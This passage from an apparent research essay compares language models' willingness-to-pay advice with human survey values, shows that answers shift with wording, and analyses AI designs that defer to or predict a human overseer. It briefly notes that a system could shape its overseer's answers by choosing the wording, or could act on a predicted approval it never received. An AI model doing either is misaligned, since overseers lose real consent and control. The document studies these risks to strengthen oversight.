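- The program that included another received a lower value only once, from Haiku at the lowest income, and the difference was within the noise.
- A watershed elsewhere never received a higher value than the household's own, in 33 comparisons.
- WTP never fell as income rose, in 69 comparisons.
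- Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models passed all of theirs.

These tests were lenient. Many values were above the highest tax, and Alexander and Kling did not score comparisons in which both values were above it. A model that always votes yes therefore has little chance of failing on scope.

As a second measure, they fitted the same type of logistic curve that analysts use for human votes. At an income of $75,000, about the average in the human survey, the fitted values in dollars a year were:

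| Area and improvement | Sonnet 5 | Terra | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own watershed, one level | 1,155 | 1,623 | 316 |
| Own watershed, at least Level 3 | 1,220 | 1,184 | 217 |
| Own watershed, at least Level 2 | 1,808 | 3,156 | 492 |
| Watershed elsewhere, one level | 462 | 925 | 165 |
| Watershed elsewhere, at least Level 3 | 485 | 541 | 95 |
| Watershed elsewhere, at least Level 2 | 651 | 801 | 225 |
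| Whole region, one level | 1,463 | 2,066 | 300 |
| Whole region, at least Level 3 | 1,058 | 1,747 | 207 |
| Whole region, at least Level 2 | 1,753 | 3,156 | 463 |

Sonnet 5's values average about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. Terra's two values of $3,156 are above the highest tax, so they depend on the curve. On this measure, Sonnet 5 gives the whole region a lower value than the local watershed in two cases, though not significantly lower. The human means are also slightly lower for the region in all three cases. Such results pass a test that allows for sampling error, even though the region is 25 times larger than the watershed.

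The models also responded more strongly to income than people do. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the two newest had income elasticities of 1.0 to 2.2, while human surveys usually find values well below one. At an elasticity of 2.2, a household earning $75,000 would pay more than five times as much as one earning $35,000, compared with about one and a half times as much at an elasticity of 0.5.

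### Why an adviser's inconsistency is an error

When a person offers less for a program that delivers more, researchers can't be sure she is mistaken. She may have limited attention, or she may want something they did not expect, like the Wisconsin residents who preferred fewer wolves. Alexander and Kling avoid this ambiguity by asking the model for advice. An adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more clean water has served the household badly, whatever the reason, so they treat such advice as an error rather than a preference.

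Equal values need not be an error under this standard, because a household that wants only its own river clean should pay the same for cleaning the region as for cleaning the local watershed. The standard applies only if the larger program contains nothing the household dislikes.

Passing the tests shows that the advice is coherent, which is necessary for trusting it but not sufficient. The tests can't show whether the values are at the right level. If we multiply all of a model's values by ten, support still falls as cost rises, larger programs still receive at least as much as smaller ones, and richer households still pay more. Alexander and Kling add that a model could pass by using a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without evaluating the scenario. A model may also have learned from the valuation literature which results economists expect.

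The human means are only estimates, so a model that departs from them isn't necessarily wrong. But the difference matters to anyone who follows the model's advice. Terra would usually recommend a yearly tax of $1,500 for a one-level improvement in the local watershed, while the average person surveyed valued that improvement at $316. Terra had only the household's size and income, and no information about whether its members cared about rivers.

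### Answers that depend on the wording

Alexander and Kling found the answers less coherent when they changed the form of the question. In an earlier round, they had asked the four older models for the highest tax a household with an income of $100,000 should pay. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, yet in the referendum it accepted $3,000 on behalf of a poorer household. Letting the models reason before they named a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

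In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) instead inferred WTP from a choice experiment. They showed models 240 pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms and asked them to choose one from each pair on a user's behalf. Smaller models often picked whichever room came first, so the main results cover three larger ones: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three valued access to the hotel club at two to four times the human estimate of HK$437, but valued a harbour view at less than the human estimate of HK$771.

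When Reusens and colleagues reworded the questions in three ways, Gemini's values changed little and GPT-4o's changed more. Llama's changed most and turned negative for some features. Swapping the order of the rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365 and lowered Llama's from HK$511 to HK$193.

Changing the length of a description had a larger effect. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and sunsets over the water nearly doubled Gemini's value for the view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. Shortening the description of the club roughly halved its value for all three models. Part of that drop may be reasonable, because the shorter text no longer mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. The rewordings and the swapped order are better evidence of instability, since they left the rooms unchanged.

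Asking a model the same question many times will not reveal this problem, because repeating an unchanged text only samples from the same answer probabilities. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since extended to newer models, explains that these probabilities depend on the exact text of the question. He asked one model to choose between a cheap, slow flight and a faster, more expensive one. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. In another model, adding five blank lines lowered it from 92% to 59%. He picked these examples because the effect was clear, so they don't show how common such changes are.

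He also tested a common sales trick, putting the word "only" before the cheaper price, in 1,024 versions of the flight question that differed slightly in wording or layout. The word made one model more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in the other 248. A researcher who used a single version could have reported any of these three results, depending on the version, no matter how many times he repeated it.

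## When an AI system asks its overseer about something nobody has considered

In those experiments, people asked language models for advice. Some designs for safe AI reverse the roles. A system that is unsure what to do asks an overseer, the human whose judgment it consults or learns to predict. If the system asks whether a project is worth the loss of a cold-water reef, the overseer may know as little about such reefs as the Norwegians did before their presentation.

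### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. Algorithms that ask for help go back at least to 1997, but nearly all earlier work on avoiding unforeseen failures assumed that the agent repeatedly meets a limited number of situations, an assumption Cohen and Hutter drop.

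Their agent holds many possible models of the world and revises the probability of each as it learns. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, say 95%, and finds the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of them. Call that reward Y. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward X it would expect if that mentor acted in that world. It defers if

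X > Y + Z,

where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero. The mentor then chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least

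1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world model and c depends on the event. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which all reward stops. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes this model into account, so it avoids the event or defers. The mentor may still cause the event, so preventing a catastrophe also requires a mentor who can be trusted not to cause one.

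The only other assumption about the mentor is that their policy belongs to a countable set of policies the agent considers possible. A policy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. The mentor may therefore be inconsistent, act at random or change over time.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, assume more about the mentor and get a limit on the number of questions. Their mentor has a fixed rule π that assigns one action to each state, and reports that action when asked. The agent mostly asks when its situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it now has in mind. Otherwise, it usually goes ahead without asking. This is safe under an assumption they call local generalization:

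|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and L is a constant. The assumption means that an answer given in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot, other things being equal.

The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, 10,000 decisions require about 1,000 questions when n is 1 and about 6,300 when n is 9. The agent becomes self-sufficient only slowly when situations can differ in many ways.

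### Predicting the answer

When Plaut and colleagues' agent reuses an old answer, it predicts what the mentor would say instead of asking. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, relies more heavily on prediction. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the chatbot to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will favor. Other researchers have trained models on people's moral choices, such as which patient should receive a kidney. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) discuss such models as a stand-in for human input in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*

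Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether systems ask when they should. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a human operator knows facts that are missing from the records, and a solver calculates how much each fact matters to the plan. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives models a tool for asking a human. Models that were given all the information solved 86% to 91% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, the best model solved 38%.

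In these two benchmarks, the missing answers exist before anyone asks for them, but an overseer may not have a ready answer when a system asks whether a reef is worth more than a harbour.

### The argument and where it comes from

Contingent valuation suggests the following argument:

1. Designs that defer to an overseer, or predict her, need an answer that exists before the question.
2. Answers about unfamiliar goods depend on the wording, the order and what else is on offer.
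3. Some of the questions an AI system asks will be just as unfamiliar to its overseer.
4. A system may therefore predict her answer accurately and still have learned an effect of the asking.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a closely related argument about the people who rate chatbots. It draws on research into political opinions and judgment, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about. Applying the argument to agents that defer to an overseer, and testing it against surveys about birds and lakes, is an inference from those separate bodies of work.

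### Does the answer have to exist beforehand?

Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not need the first premise. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of ½. The mentor's choices reflect no preference, yet the guarantees hold. The agent observes the reward directly, so it learns to choose the better action more than half the time. An overseer who makes up her answers on the spot also has a policy in their sense, as long as the history determines the probability of each answer. But if the reward is itself an overseer's rating, the same doubt applies to the reward.

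The theorem also offers less protection when the overseer is undecided. According to one corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the overseer would never take. If she would approve draining a wetland on one day in twenty, the corollary doesn't rule out the agent draining it. The agent will also ask her less and less often, whether or not she ever makes up her mind.

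Plaut and colleagues' design needs a fixed answer for each state. An overseer who approves a plan under one wording and rejects it under another has no fixed answer unless the description of the state includes the wording. Including the wording meets this mathematical requirement, but the system then learns one answer for each wording and still has no basis for choosing between them.

Permission is a different case, because an overseer's "yes" creates it even if she had never thought about the matter before. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates questions that request a missing fact from questions that request approval, such as whether the agent may permanently delete a file. A system that skips the question because it predicts she would approve the deletion does not have her permission.

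The premise therefore holds only where a system using these designs treats the predicted answer as evidence of what the overseer wanted all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes an intermediate position, arguing that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values but should not be the target of alignment. On this view, an overseer's improvised answer is still useful, but a system needs to estimate how much the question shaped it.

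### How much overseers' answers vary

The best evidence on repeated answers comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. People answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. The larger study analysed 52 people. On the three easy pairs, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs, they chose their more frequent answer 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer.

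Few people have ever allocated a kidney, so the 99% figure counts against the idea that unfamiliar questions always produce unstable answers. People were most likely to waver when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients nearly equally. If an overseer is nearly indifferent between two options, it matters little to her which answer a system follows.

However, these results mainly measure random error, the e in the earlier formula v + b + e. Finding b, the shift that the questionnaire adds to a person's prior value v, requires changing the question, and Boerstler and colleagues changed only the order.

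Ghafouri and colleagues studied wording using an existing dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs are too few to show how common such effects are. Some raters may also have seen a difference that the researchers did not, or misread a technical phrase.

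In a second dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In that case, there may be no value to predict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse output reflect stable preferences, but expect the problem to be greatest for abstract and value-laden judgments.

The second premise is therefore true of some answers, but nobody can assume it is true of a particular one. The valuation literature supports this, since respondents to well-designed surveys often give higher values for larger amounts of a good.

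### How overseers differ from shoppers

The shoppers in the bird survey had about ten minutes and a booklet, and they had nobody to ask. An overseer may be an expert who has days to decide, can question the system, and can choose between plans without naming a price. Each advantage helps, but none guarantees a reliable answer.

Experts know about the good being valued, but may not have practice in weighing it against other things. A marine biologist knows what lives on a reef but may never have had to decide how many jobs the reef is worth. Experience with a type of system does not guarantee agreement either. Pochampally asked three computer science students with experience of AI to label 156 proposed actions, mostly involving everyday matters such as files, calendars and purchases. All three agreed on how the agent should respond in only 79 cases.

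It seems that haste did not cause the kidney respondents' changes of mind, and that more time would therefore not have helped them. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. But a few extra seconds are hardly comparable to the week that respondents had between meetings about Scottish geese. Systems designed to defer to an overseer could allow delays that long, since they ask fewer questions as they learn and could give the overseer more time for each one.

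Letting the overseer ask questions of her own may matter more. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Six were unsure about their judgments, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Four changed their opinions during the interview. An overseer who can request missing information is likely to give a better answer than one who can only reply to a template, though the system will learn little from her first reply.

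Choosing between plans avoids the difficulty of expressing concern in dollars, but answers can still be inconsistent, as they were when McFadden asked yes-or-no questions about wilderness areas.

An overseer also has a disadvantage that the shoppers did not, because the system asking the question may have written the description, chosen the alternatives and decided when to ask. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems help shape what people attend to and come to want, so alignment cannot simply match existing preferences. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the mentor's policy may depend on everything the agent has done, so a mentor still meets the assumption even if the agent has influenced the mentor's answers.

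### Which questions reach the overseer

Most questions in current benchmarks are about databases, code, files and calendars, which have little in common with coral. The third premise is about future systems with wider responsibilities, so these benchmarks cannot establish it.

The way these systems are designed gives a reason to expect such questions. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks mainly when a situation is unlike those it already knows. It starts with no knowledge, so many of its early questions are about things the overseer knows well. Once it has learned the common cases, it asks increasingly about rare ones, which are more likely to be new to the overseer too. So even if the average question over the system's lifetime is easy, the later ones, which take up most of the overseer's attention, may be hard.

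A good record on familiar questions may then be misleading. Suppose a system predicts its overseer correctly in 95% of routine cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and one case in a hundred is unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is 94.65%, so the poor performance on unfamiliar cases barely affects the total.

### What an accurate prediction captures

Accurate predictions of the overseer's answers to unfamiliar questions would not show that the system had learned the overseer's values, v. If the system always asks in the same way, the bias from the form of the question, b, is the same every time. A predictor trained on many answers averages out the random error, e, and learns v + b. Testing it on new answers to the same form of question can't separate v from b, because those answers contain the same bias.

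Suppose overseers approve 70% of a set of plans when the description begins with the benefits and 40% when it begins with the harms. A system trained only on descriptions that begin with the benefits could predict its overseers' decisions almost perfectly. Its predictions would be wrong for at least 30% of the plans if someone described the harms first, and nothing in the training data would show this.

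Boerstler and colleagues show that predictions of a person's choices can also depend on the day the person answered. They trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and applied the models to every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. Some disagreement is inevitable with so little data, since models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed on 89%. Models of different people agreed on 73%, although those models were less noisy because they used data from all sessions.

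The conclusion is therefore possible but not inevitable. The cases below apply figures from the valuation literature to imagined systems, and none of the studies of AI overseers tested these cases.

### Case one: a hundred ponds

A system that manages waste-oil ponds has learned that households would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds. Shoppers asked about 200,000 birds offered only about $88, but if the system multiplies $80 by 100, it predicts that households would pay $8,000 and recommends netting that costs each household $1,000.

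A better predictor would learn from both answers, for example by fitting the curve 80 × (birds/2,000)^0.02. This predicts $84 for 20,000 birds, close to the $78 that shoppers offered. That is a success by the usual standard, but the system's actions now depend on how it divides up its questions. Suppose there are 100 ponds, each of which kills 2,000 birds a year and costs $10 per household to cover. If the system asks about each pond separately, it predicts $80 every time and covers them all, at a total cost of $1,000 per household. If it asks about all the ponds at once, it predicts $88 and covers none.

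Plaut and colleagues' agent would not multiply the answer for 2,000 birds to get one for 200,000. The two cases are so different that it would ask again. But after one approval it might treat the other 99 ponds as familiar and cover them without asking, unless its description of the situation included what it had already spent. Neither $8,000 nor $88 is a safe guide to what people want.

### Case two: two plans

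Suppose a resident would pay $60 to have either of two similar lakes cleaned, or $90 for both, and each cleanup would cost her $50. She approves both cleanups if the system asks about each lake as if it were the only one, but refuses to have both cleaned if it asks about them together, because the total cost of $100 is more than the $90 she would pay.

Her answers are consistent. The system would be wrong to act on both approvals, or to assume that the second lake is so similar to the first that it need not ask. It should clean one lake and then ask about the other, which is now worth only $30 to her.

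Another overseer would also pay $60 for one lake, but she offers $60 for the second even after the first is clean, and only $65 for both. She approves the first plan and, once it is complete, the second, but rejects the two together. These answers contradict each other, because if she prefers one clean lake to none at these costs, and two to one, she should prefer two to none. A system will clean both lakes if it asks her step by step, but neither if it asks about the package. More data of either kind would only make the system more confident in its predictions.

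### Case three: a refusal

An AI system is planning a power line near an old forest. The direct route would destroy the forest. A small detour would add $400,000 to the cost of the direct route and destroy a tenth of the forest, while a wide detour would add $1 million and leave the forest intact. The system asks its overseer what the forest is worth, and she replies that she will not put a price on it.

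| How the system codes the refusal | Value it uses | Route with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | Direct |
| Missing, replaced by an estimate from similar forests | $600,000 | Small detour |
| Absolute ban on damage | No finite sum | Wide detour |

With the estimate, the direct route costs $600,000 in lost forest. The small detour costs $400,000 plus $60,000 in lost forest, and the wide detour costs $1 million.

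She did not choose any of these routes. She may object to pricing forests but accept the small detour, or she may want the forest left alone at any cost. People who refuse to name a sum in surveys include both kinds. The system should record her refusal as a response to the question itself, then show her the three routes and ask which she would approve.

Some question formats don't allow the respondent to refuse. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the preferences of language models, presents two outcomes and tells the respondent to reply only with "A" or "B". If an AI system used that template with its overseer, it would record a preference even when the overseer wanted to refuse. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor has to select an action and can decline only if the available actions include doing nothing, which may itself be harmful.

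### Checks the system could run

Survey researchers vary the question to find out what the answers depend on, and a system could do the same with its own queries:

| Check | What the system varies | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Only the day | The answer changes | The options are nearly equal to her |
| Wording | Descriptions with the same facts | Answers change more often than on repetition | One version implies something extra |
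| Order | The position of the options | She tends to choose the first | None, if the descriptions are identical |
| Scope | The amount at stake, with different overseers | Approval hardly changes after a large increase | They already have enough of the good |
| Package | One plan, a second once the first is in place, both against neither | Yes, yes, no | She learned something between questions |
| Refusal | Whether she can decline or say that she doesn't know | Answers disappear when she can decline | She had no time to think |

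A disagreement between two answers proves little by itself. If answers are as stable as Boerstler and colleagues found on controversial pairs, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five even if the wording had no effect. Suppose a change of wording raises this to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the system would need almost 140 pairs of answers with the same wording and as many with different wording, or about 550 answers in all. It therefore has to check whole classes of questions, which uses up many of the queries that prediction was supposed to save. For rating projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items as a compromise that requires fewer answers.

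The system should also examine its results before averaging them. *Utility Engineering* varies the order of the options and combines the answers. If an overseer always picks the first option, each option ends up chosen 50% of the time, the same as for someone who is indifferent. The system can tell these cases apart by comparing the answers from each order.

Scope checks work best as external tests, in which several overseers each see one amount. With only one overseer, the system can leave time between the questions, but it will still be hard to tell whether the overseer considered the new amount or remembered the earlier answer. To keep the system from settling on whichever wording gets approval, someone else should write the versions of the question, or the system should choose among them at random and record which one it used.

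Researchers have tried only some of these checks on people who judge AI. Ghafouri and colleagues tested repetition and wording on people who rate chatbot outputs and requests. Boerstler and colleagues tested repetition with a varied order, but on questions about kidney allocation. Pochampally tested five equivalent formats on ten language models, not people, and found that the format changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. None of the three tested the package check, which would be the most informative for the lakes.

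### Reporting the instability

Once a system finds unstable answers, it could discard them, give them less weight or show them to the overseer. Discarding them changes whose judgments count, as it does with protest answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had given harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing raters produces a better model.

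The system can show the overseer her own answers so that she can correct them. It could tell her that she approved each lake in turn but rejected the two together, and ask which answer she wants to keep. If she still stands by her correction a week later, the system can follow it. If she changes whichever answer the system questions, it should report that it has no settled instruction and postpone any step it cannot undo.

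Consistency checks can also miss that a person has understood a question differently from how it was meant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Similarly, an overseer who assumes that the small detour spares the whole forest could approve it under every wording and in every order. To discover her assumption, the system has to ask what she thinks will happen to the trees.
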